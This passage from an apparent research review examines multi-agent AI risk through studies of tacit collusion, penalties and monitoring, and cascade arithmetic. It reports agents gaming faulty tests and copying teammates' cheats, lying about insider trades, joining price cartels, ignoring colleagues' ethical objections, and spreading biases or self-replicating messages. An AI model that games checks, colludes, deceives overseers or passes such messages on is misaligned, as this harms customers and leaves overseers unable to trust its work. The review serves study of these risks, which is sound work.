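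Tacit collusion is harder to answer in this way. Suppose a shop's agent is considering a price cut but knows that its rival's agent would match it within seconds. The cut would gain no customers and would cost both shops money, so the agent leaves the price alone. The rival's agent reasons the same way. Neither agent has made a proposal that the other could refuse. Competition law generally targets agreements, so a seller that independently decides to follow a rival's price has usually done nothing illegal. Each shop gets what it wanted from its agent, and customers pay more. An agent that turned down every email about price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena could still have kept prices high in this way.

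Whether tacit collusion counts as misalignment depends on whether "aligned" means loyal to the principal or good for everyone. If it means loyal, these agents are aligned, so there is no misalignment for communication to amplify, and the harm they do counts against the skeptics' premise that aligned agents do no serious harm together. If it means good for everyone, the agents are misaligned, but it is hard to say what they should do instead. Ignoring rivals' prices would stop them from matching price cuts, which is ordinary competition. A shop also has little reason to buy an agent that will give up profit to benefit other shops' customers.

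Tacit collusion is also weak evidence that messages between agents add risk, because the sellers need only public prices to collude. The problem comes far more from several agents acting in the same market than from their communication.

Most of this is an old problem, because human sellers also collude, both in secret meetings and by watching competitors' prices. AI agents differ largely in degree, since software can reprice constantly and language models can propose a cartel in the first round. Some variations may be newer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso (2026) on shopping assistants, the agents that choose products for consumers. Online platforms and the sellers that use them can each learn independently to exploit the same biases in those assistants, and so harm consumers without agreeing to anything.

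### Remedies from competition law

Competition authorities can make collusion unprofitable, so they don't need to make sellers well-meaning. Idowu and colleagues, whose 2026 classification Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use, list the main methods as penalties, leniency for members who report a cartel, monitoring and audits, changes to market structure, and governance rules. All of these could apply to AI agents in some form.

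The Bertrand calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose that sellers who keep prices high each face a probability *p* per round of paying a fine *F*, that a seller who undercuts escapes the fine, and that the cartel carries on after paying. The condition for a lasting high price becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n* + *pF*/Π.

If two sellers split a profit of $100 a round and each faces a 10% chance per round of a $200 fine, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.7. That would stop impatient sellers but do little to deter agents that reprice every day and have a δ close to 1. To deter those agents, the expected fine must be about as large as each seller's share of the profit. That share is $50 a round here, so with a 10% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be about $500.

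Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in a Cournot market like the one Lin and colleagues had used. They ran two-firm markets with six combinations of models, some pairing models from different companies, under three sets of rules. In one, nothing discouraged collusion, and in another, each agent's instructions included a written ban. In the third, a program monitored the market's public results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list, which also explained how an offender could return to good standing. The program kept a permanent log and never changed the agents' choices directly.

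Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without any rules and in five runs (5.6%) with enforced penalties. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. Similarly, in Onyame and colleagues' trading simulation, teams told to act ethically still traded on the tip and kept lying about it in 80% of runs when the firm's survival was under threat. A further round of honesty training, in which a smaller honest model guided a larger one, cut this to 3%. Instructions seem to improve agents' behaviour much less than training or enforced penalties do.

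Enforced penalties change what agents gain by colluding but leave the agents and their channels as they were, so they don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. Using them also doesn't require a theory of an agent's motives. A credible penalty should deter agents like Opus 4.8, which turned down some cartels because it expected trouble.

Monitoring also helped in the Colosseum experiments, where Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared records. But auditing messages would do nothing about sellers that communicate only through their prices, and a program that watches prices has to distinguish harmful coordination from useful cooperation. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. They also point out that it can be hard to tell which agent is responsible for a collusive outcome,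 and that agents' identities are fluid. An operator can delete an agent that has a bad record and replace it with a fresh copy, whereas a company that loses its licence can't easily come back under another name.

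## Whether agents make one another behave worse

In contagion, a bad behaviour, goal or belief passes from one agent to another through what they read. Unlike colluding agents, which each expect to gain, the agent that picks it up may gain nothing. The skeptics' first premise is that an agent that behaves well alone will still behave well when other agents write to it. That premise is doubtful if the same model, with the same instructions and tools, misbehaves more often among other agents than it does alone.

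An agent might copy what its peers do, accept what they tell it, or pick up a trait from text that never mentions that trait. Attackers can exploit all of this with self-spreading prompts, but agents can also influence one another in these ways during ordinary work.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most direct test. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

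OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teammates did not cause all of that jump. The team instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment is a fairer comparison because it varied the number of accepted cheats in the file.

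| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a teammate's cheat made a large difference to all three models but none to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result is close to the invented example of agents that share tricks, and it is what the amplifier claim predicts.

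Vaid also presented the same cheat in two ways. All 84 agents cheated when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. So a tester could have found most of this weakness by planting a cheat in the history of one agent working alone.

Agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one, and the one they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat leads agents to think cheating is allowed, and that even a rejected one shows them a method, since every honest solution had failed the faulty test. If that is right, hiding rejected work from other agents should help more than labelling it.

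In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

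Good behaviour spread as well. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number fell to 12, and after a second warning it fell to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning. Even so, an operator who cut the channel to stop the cheating would also have blocked the warnings.

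A second study found a much smaller effect. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave similar impossible coding tasks to 420 teams, each with three agents running one of seven models. A scripted fourth teammate admitted to cheating, reported the problem honestly, or said nothing. Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases when the teammate said nothing, 66.2% when it admitted to cheating, and 55.7% when it reported the problem.

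Those averages combine models that behaved very differently. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did, so a cheating teammate made little or no difference to these four. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time beside a silent teammate, 98.3% beside a cheating one and 45.0% beside an honest one. Each of the seven models had the same number of agents, so DeepSeek's 20-point rise beside a cheating teammate accounts for 2.9 points of the 3.3-point rise in the overall average. Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers mattered only to models that had "not yet decided".

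The two experiments differ in ways that probably explain the gap. Vaid's agents saw working code for their own problem, marked as approved, whereas Ozer and colleagues gave each agent a different task and a teammate that only described what it had done. They also told every agent that it had already failed three times, which led many to cheat before a teammate had said anything. Their baseline was an agent with a silent teammate, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have behaved without a team.

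### Teams that leave out the objector

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared whole pieces of work rather than small acts by a single agent, such as copying a cheat. They gave 12 tasks to one agent and to an organisation of agents running the same model. Ten tasks, modelled on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, were to write business proposals. The other two were to produce software.

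One client was a bank that wanted to make more money from loans and had noticed that poorer and minority customers paid the most in fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. An organisation of Opus 4.1 agents suggested finding these customers by their zip codes and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

An AI grader scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, and single agents averaged 2.92 points higher than organisations. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. Human raters, who scored 74 proposals without knowing where they came from, also rated single agents higher, at 0.72 out of 1 compared with 0.38 for organisations.

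It is less clear that the agents made one another worse. Some of them raised ethical objections by email. Their colleagues ignored the messages, then stopped writing to the objectors and carried on without them. The objectors hadn't changed their minds, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, never considered the ethics. That is mostly a failure of the division of labour, as with the specialists that completed harmful tasks in the experiments by Hagag and colleagues. A case from the software tasks looks more like influence. An agent that had written a fairly balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and didn't point out the conflict.

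The ignored emails are a problem for Christiano's argument that aligned systems would speak up about a harmful plan. Some of these agents did speak up, but they had no way to stop the others and nobody outside the organisation to tell.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the organisation's ethics score fell below the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

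| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Choosing which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |

If the newer model, Opus 4.5, is used as a proxy for an aligned one, the answer to the alignment test is "yes" on two tasks and "no" on the third, the news task. There, Opus 4.5 improved on its predecessor by the same amount alone and in an organisation, so the gap between the two settings did not change. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap. For GPT-4.1, this was because it scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

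### Believing other agents

An agent can also go wrong by trusting another agent. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers instructed one member of an AI hiring panel to be biased about ethnicity, then withdrew the instruction after two rounds. By then the bias had spread to the rest of the panel, and it persisted. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) describes a similar failure in which no agent was instructed to be biased. The first agent in a chain read a neutral document and took it as a reason to favour the youngest candidate, and later agents treated that reasoning as confirmation.

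Anthropic's test with the lying scout measured how well a model resists this kind of influence. Nobody had told the listening agent that a scout might be unreliable, so it had to work that out over ten to fifteen decisions. Newer models were better at this, and Mythos 5 was much harder to fool than the Sonnet models.

Anthropic also tested for the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that, when pooled, favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups of other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These agents either kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

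Cutting off communication would not have helped these groups, because no member could find the right answer without the others' facts. Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious of one another would fix the first problem and worsen the second. Agents need to judge whom to believe and when, and people get a good deal of help with that from courts, reputations and peer review.

### Traits that nobody states

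The bad influence described so far has been visible in the text. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's character drifts through contact alone. They ran more than 3,500 games with four models. In each game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, three agents played five rounds and talked briefly before each choice. The agents answered yes-or-no questionnaires about 12 traits, including agreeableness and psychopathy, before and after playing.

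The psychopathy score of Meta's Llama 3.3 rose by 17 points out of 100 after games against players with the same neutral instructions. It rose by 35 points when one opponent had instructions to lie and another to be kind. DeepSeek V3.2 also became more antisocial, and more so when an opponent had instructions to lie. OpenAI's gpt-oss hardly changed, and Qwen 2.5 became slightly less Machiavellian.

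Comparing the two kinds of companion gives good evidence that a bad companion affects some models. The drift among identical players is harder to interpret, because five rounds of competition against a simple scripted opponent might produce the same drift. A model that agrees with more of the antisocial statements on a questionnaire also may not act on them.

Repeating an agent's original instructions before each turn was meant to help, but it made Llama's agreeableness fall by 46 points instead of 32. Chang and colleagues explain that the instructions leave out most of a model's character. A simpler explanation is that they began with "You are a competitive game player", so repeating them may have encouraged competition. Llama's agreeableness fell by only 6 points when the researchers identified traits the model strongly agreed with before the game and added reminders of them, such as a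 sentence about treating people with kindness. This method requires no access to the model's inner workings, so an operator could try it on a commercial model.

Traits can also spread through text that seems unrelated to them. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) relied on the finding that telling a language model to love a particular three-digit number can change its unrelated preferences. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the number 613 is associated with a preference for lions. Weckbecker and colleagues told the first agent in a chain of six to love a number associated with an animal and to pass the enthusiasm on. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

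Numbers linked to lions made the first agent name lions about 20 times as often as random numbers did. For the sixth agent, the factor was about two. The agents had passed on a preference that neither a reader of their messages nor a filter for suspicious content would have detected.

The effect on honesty was much weaker. Weckbecker and colleagues picked some numbers that made the model answer factual questions more truthfully and others that made it answer less truthfully, then tested them in a chain of three agents. The third agent got 73.8% of the questions right after conversations about "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after conversations about "truthful" ones. With no conversation at all, the model scored 78.7%, so talking about any number lowered accuracy roughly ten times as much as the choice of number did. Weckbecker and colleagues call the effect on behaviour modest, and *Thought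 Virus* no longer had the phrase "viral misalignment" in its subtitle by the time of the machine-learning conference ICML. The links between numbers and traits also differ from model to model, so the effect should mostly disappear in a chain of different models.

### How hard it is to spread a bad idea

If contagion were a serious danger today, it should be easy to cause on purpose. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to cause it with their specially bred messages and found it hard. In the team of coding agents, the ideology of AI dominance took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but never among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A harmless obsession spread much more easily. One group of Haiku 4.5 agents became preoccupied with whale welfare and began writing software to translate whale song.

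To test whether an idea could spread further, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and wiped each agent's memory between meetings, except for its files. Many ideologies disappeared as agents passed them on. After several retellings, a message about the supremacy of machine intelligence had become a suggestion to write some monitoring scripts. Most of the messages that survived included an instruction to copy them word for word.

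An idea spreads through a large population only if each carrier passes it on to more than one other agent on average, so a carrier that succeeds in a fraction *p* of its meetings needs more than 1/*p* meetings. In the tests of messages that told agents to do something specific, such as running an unknown script, agents that had copied the message into their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so they would need two meetings. Agents that had saved it in some other file succeeded only 17% of the time and would need six. Agents with a job to do also passed messages on less often, usually because they focused on the job and forgot.

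The warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and agents that had received it often persuaded the carrier to delete the message from its own instructions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, where a message has to compete with everyone else's posts, the same breeding methods produced nothing that spread.

They conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Such a message takes a lot of work to create and may fail on a different model. An attacker usually has easier options, such as taking over one agent on a shared machine or flooding a site with spam. Developers are already reducing the danger as a side effect of training models to refuse harmful requests.

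This is strong evidence for the skeptics, because the researchers chose the messages, the models and the setting, and a paragraph of text was still enough to counter the messages. The tests were limited, though. The researchers bred most of the messages on only two models and gave the agents about ten turns to talk. They also expect the danger to grow once companies run many specialised agents, because a message may then be the only way to reach the agent with access to something valuable. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that the messages most likely to arise and spread among real agents may be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

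A cheat probably spread so easily in Vaid's experiments because it helped the agents finish the task they were already working on, whereas adopting an ideology would have meant dropping that task for a new goal. The same may be true of the OpenAI agents that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue an attack.

### Whether resistance can be trained

Skeptics reply that susceptibility to peers is a trait of the individual model, so developers can train it away like any other fault. They have good examples of models that did better without their developers needing a theory of groups. Opus 5.5 ignored every accepted cheat, Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues had found, and Mythos 5 was the hardest to fool.

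Vaid answers that testing a model alone will miss the trait, and recommends showing models other agents' graded work during safety tests. GPT-4.1 looks fairly honest at 9% and quite dishonest at 86%. Good results in one setting also may not carry over to another. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These positions differ less than they seem to, since a tester can confront a single agent with a staged cheat or a false report. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that such tests might in theory bring out the same behaviour, but argues that they can't show how a large group would develop. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose training cuts the chance that an agent passes on a bad idea at each meeting from 90% to 30%. If each agent meets two others, the idea dies out because each agent passes it to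 fewer than one other on average, but if each meets six, it could still spread.

One experiment could distinguish between the two views. A developer would train two versions of the same model for the same length of time. The first would practise only on tasks it does alone, until it no longer cheats or lies on them. The second would also practise on tasks with scripted teammates that cheat, lie or make excuses. Both versions would then do unfamiliar work, alone and in groups of live agents, with the same instructions and no planted misbehaviour.

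If the first version behaves as well in groups as it does alone, the skeptics are right, and developers can largely ignore which other agents a model works with. If only the second version behaves well in groups, the fault is still in the individual model, but developers have to expose the model to other agents' behaviour to find and fix that fault. If the second version passes every scripted test and still misbehaves in live groups, something about the interaction is responsible, and the skeptics' opponents have the evidence they need. The comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 is a rough version of this experiment, but those two models differ in far more than how they learned to treat other agents.

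The developer should also measure what the second version loses. An agent trained to resist its peers might ignore an honest warning or the only peer that has the decisive fact. It might also become unpleasant to deal with. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed some of Claude's lying and price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena to business training and to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. The Foundation reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still found that model joining some cartels.

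## Whether a group can do more than one agent with the same resources

An agent that its peers can't corrupt might still be more dangerous in a group, if the group can do things that no agent could do alone. The fourth premise of the skeptical case is that this possibility matters little. If a group can only do what one agent could do with the same amount of computation, then communication adds no new dangerous ability, because anyone who wanted that ability could run one agent for longer.

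### What to hold equal

Language models read and write text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word, and companies usually charge by the token. Groups use many tokens because every agent reads the task and then what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of a small model debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The average debate used 19,571 tokens, about as many as 22 separate attempts by one copy.

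Extra attempts help even when the agents don't communicate. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and makes its mistakes independently. A majority vote of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 21 is right 83%. In practice, attempts share many mistakes, so the gain is smaller. But anyone who compares a debate with a single attempt will mistakenly attribute some of that gain to communication.

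Comparing a group's debate with a single attempt can be misleading. In Choi and colleagues' 2025 results, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, discussion made the group's answers worse, even though the debate scored higher than one attempt. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, one attempt scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a majority vote on the answers those five agents gave before the debate scored 74.7%.

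The resources that count include tokens, the price of the models, the time taken and how often agents can check their work with a tool. A group may match a single agent on one of these but not on another. A single agent that does as well with the same resources or fewer is enough to show that a group gains nothing, but showing that a group does gain requires a comparison with a single agent that had at least as many resources.

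Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies. Groups had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they no longer won when compared with several independent attempts. Against the fairer baselines, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not win in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these figures don't show how often groups help in general.

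### Questions with many steps

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the spouse of a certain book's author was born. The single agent and each kind of group had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

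| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The groups outperformed the single agents only at 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully. At 10,000 tokens, debate had nearly caught up with the single agents, but the single agents used much less of their token allowance.

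Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. An agent writes a message using what it knows, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent had. If one agent has all the relevant material, dividing the work among several can lose information but can't add any.

The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given, which real models don't. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the tokens in the text with random ones. The single agent still did better than the chain when 30% were replaced, but the chain did better at 70%. A group might also do better on a long, messy job for the same reason, although adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the result.

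*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on simulated household tasks. A planner, a worker and a critic together completed 76.9% of the tasks, compared with 75.4% for one agent, a difference that could easily be chance. The group made 1.8 times as many calls to the model. All the agents ran on one small model, and the planner and critic never changed what the worker decided to do.

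### How teams scale

Results vary much more when agents use tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving single agents and teams the same total budget. Teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse.

The best result came from financial research, where one agent could read a company's filings while others looked into its regulators and operations. The worst came from making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Teams there wasted their budget on invented subtasks, such as assigning an agent to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

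Kim and colleagues also measured how errors grow in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent checking the others | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Lead agent plus messages between equals | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

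The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work their errors caused, not of how much more often they failed. Separate agents failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error growth by itself was not a significant predictor of success.

Errors grew most among the agents that could not communicate, which counts against the view that communication mainly spreads mistakes. Letting agents debate as equals raised the share of completed tasks from 37.0% to 47.7%. Some of that gain probably reflects a poor baseline, because the separate agents' answers were joined together without any comparison or vote.

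The same table can therefore support both sides. A communicating team gains at most about one percentage point over one agent that has the whole budget, but more than ten over the same number of agents without a channel. The first comparison is the right one for an attacker who has a fixed budget and can choose how to use it. The second is closer to the channel test, and is right for a developer who already runs a thousand agents on separate jobs and wants to know what happens if they find a way to communicate.

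### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic compared how well cooperating and separate agents find security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents a shared forum, a virtual computer each and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic assigned the separate agents to particular sections of the code. Both groups ran Claude Mythos Preview.

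| | Cooperating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Flaws in the core code | roughly 133 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | about 200,000 | about 310,000 |

The cooperating agents found almost 13 times as many flaws but used about four times as many tokens, so they found about three times as many flaws per token. They could also search anywhere, whereas the separate agents had instructions to stay in each project's core directories. About half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories.

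"Comparable" may slightly understate how well the cooperating agents did. The last row of the table counts all 27 million of their tokens, including those used outside the core code, and they still used fewer tokens per flaw. But "roughly half" is imprecise, and another run might have gone differently.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. That is a small share of 266 but more than half of the 21 that the separate agents found. The cooperating agents missed the other nine. The separate agents also seem to have stopped long before they ran out of flaws to find. Since the cooperating agents found more than half of the separate agents' flaws, they probably found a similar share of all the flaws that such agents could find in the core code, which would put that total at about 230. With another 20 million tokens, the separate agents might have found many more.

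A skeptic can conclude that the forum added little where the two methods searched the same code, and that most of the remaining difference came from the instructions. Anthropic could also have told the separate agents to search everywhere. The model also mattered a lot, since cooperating agents running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

The opposing argument is that choosing where to search was part of what the group did well. Its members moved to the code where flaws seemed easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Separate agents with the same freedom might have duplicated one another's work, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a different project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

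A proper test of the channel would use the same 45 agents, the same instructions and the same 27 million tokens, but disconnect the forum. Anthropic did not report one. Its experiment shows that cooperating agents can find many flaws at a reasonable price, but not how many of those they would have missed without the forum. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search.

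### Groups that get in their own way

Agents in the flaw search didn't depend on one another's work, so one agent's mistake did little harm to the rest. Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, a job with many dependencies. The games were all bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players couldn't make sense of the controls. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

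The models failed in different ways, though. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by keeping to their own files and barely working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

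This is good evidence that large teams waste effort, but weak evidence that one agent would have done better, because Anthropic didn't report what a single agent could build in the same time. Anthropic also attributes the bad games partly to the models' poor taste, which a single agent would have too.

Teams can also waste effort by agreeing too readily. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which up to 27 agents pursue shared goals. When the agents planned a scavenger hunt for people, they praised and added to one another's ideas until, within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. The plan collapsed. Kozobarich expects better models to work better individually, but not necessarily as a group. The AI Village is not a controlled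 experiment, so it can't show how much of this a single agent would also have done.

In Anthropic's experiment in which four agents had to pool their private facts, a single agent given all the facts did better than the groups, even those running Mythos 5. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with a much smaller model. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%, while five agents who debated with the evidence split among them scored 18.2%, worse than guessing among the four options. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

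These results show that pooling facts is hard, but the single agent had the advantage of starting with all the facts, and often no agent has them all. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. They can only guess unless all three tosses are shared. An agent that hasn't learned the other two results can't work out the answer by thinking longer.

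Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that communication can also raise accuracy when agents have an outside way to check their answers, or when they run different models that make different mistakes. Hacking often meets the first condition, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. Agents in different parts of a network will also see different things. Tests in which every agent reads the same exam question are therefore a poor guide to what a group of hacking agents could do.

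### Time and sacrifice

A group of agents can finish a task sooner than one agent with the same total budget. This matters in an attack because the defenders may notice and respond. Suppose an attack would take one agent 100 hours, and 90 of those hours are work that could be shared. Fifty agents could finish in just under 12 hours. If only half the work could be shared, they would need 51 hours.

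*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports gains of this kind from agents that learned to program a robot to make toast. Four cooperating Claude Code agents scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours, while one agent with a larger exploration budget scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. Two OpenAI Codex agents matched the score of one, but took 9.2 hours instead of 14.2. This was a single task, and parallel work usually trades some efficiency for speed.

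A skeptic can answer that agents can work in parallel without communicating, as Anthropic's separate flaw-finders did. But someone has to divide the work and combine the results, and if the task changes partway through, the agents need to be told. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time a team saves depends on how well its lead agent organises the work, not on how many sub-agents run at once.

Groups can also run experiments that would be pointless for an agent working alone. Suppose an agent can test a possible trick only by breaking its own copy of the task. Alone, it gains nothing from the test because it has no task left to use the trick on. In a group of 100, a test with a 10% chance of success uses up one task, but the other 99 agents can use the trick if it works, so the test could save about ten tasks on average. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and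 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents did this during the Hugging Face incident, and judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

One agent with 100 copies of the task could run the same experiments, so a skeptic can say that the extra copies made the difference. That is a fair point about equal resources, but each of OpenAI's agents had only its own task, and communication let them pool their tasks.

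### How quickly the evidence is changing

Most of the evidence against groups comes from small models or from models released in 2025. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents, and warned that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Since then, developers have begun to train models to lead teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps. The next version, K2.6, raised those limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Such teams have much larger budgets, so their size alone doesn't show that they beat a single agent with the same resources.

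Newer models coordinate better, as Sonnet 5 did in the game experiment and Mythos 5 did with split information. But single agents are improving too, so groups add less. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, groups will keep losing their advantage on today's tasks and will be most useful on tasks that single agents still usually fail, including the attacks that defenders currently assume no AI system can carry out.

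## Whether failures can spread faster than people can respond

The other half of the fourth premise concerns speed. A group of agents might do damage before anyone can step in, even if the group can do nothing that a single agent couldn't. The main worry is a cascade, in which one agent's failure causes failures in others. For example, an agent might publish a sales forecast that is far too high. The purchasing agents that read it would order too much stock, and their suppliers' agents would then hire trucks that nobody needs.

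### How a cascade grows

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, the chain dies out, and the average number of failures, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

That comes to two failures if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. Suppose R is 1.5, each step takes one minute and people need 15 minutes to respond. The fifteenth step alone adds about 440 failures on average (1.5¹⁵). The table shows the total up to that point and how it changes if one assumption is different.

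| Situation | Average total of failures |
|---|---|
| R is 1.5, steps take 1 minute, people respond after 15 minutes | about 1,300 |
| People respond after 5 minutes | 21 |
| Steps take 3 minutes | 21 |
| R is 0.75 | 4 |

Slowing the agents down therefore helps as much as speeding people up. If R is well below 1, neither matters much, because the chain ends by itself.

R depends on both the agents and their connections, as it does for ideas that spread between agents. If five agents read each failing agent's output, and each has a 30% chance of failing as a result, R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Either halving that chance or cutting the readers from five to two would bring R below 1 and end the cascade, as the amplifier claim implies.

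The total number of failures changes sharply when R is near 1, which is a problem for skeptics. With five readers, an 18% chance that each one fails gives an R of 0.9 and an average of ten failures. A 22% chance gives an R of 1.1, and the chain can grow without limit. A tester who measured one agent at a time would probably see little difference between 18% and 22%.

These figures are averages, and a chain can die out early by chance. With five readers and a 30% chance each, about a third of chains die out even though R is 1.5. The calculation also assumes there are always more agents that haven't failed yet, but a small group would run out of them.

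### Failing together without a chain
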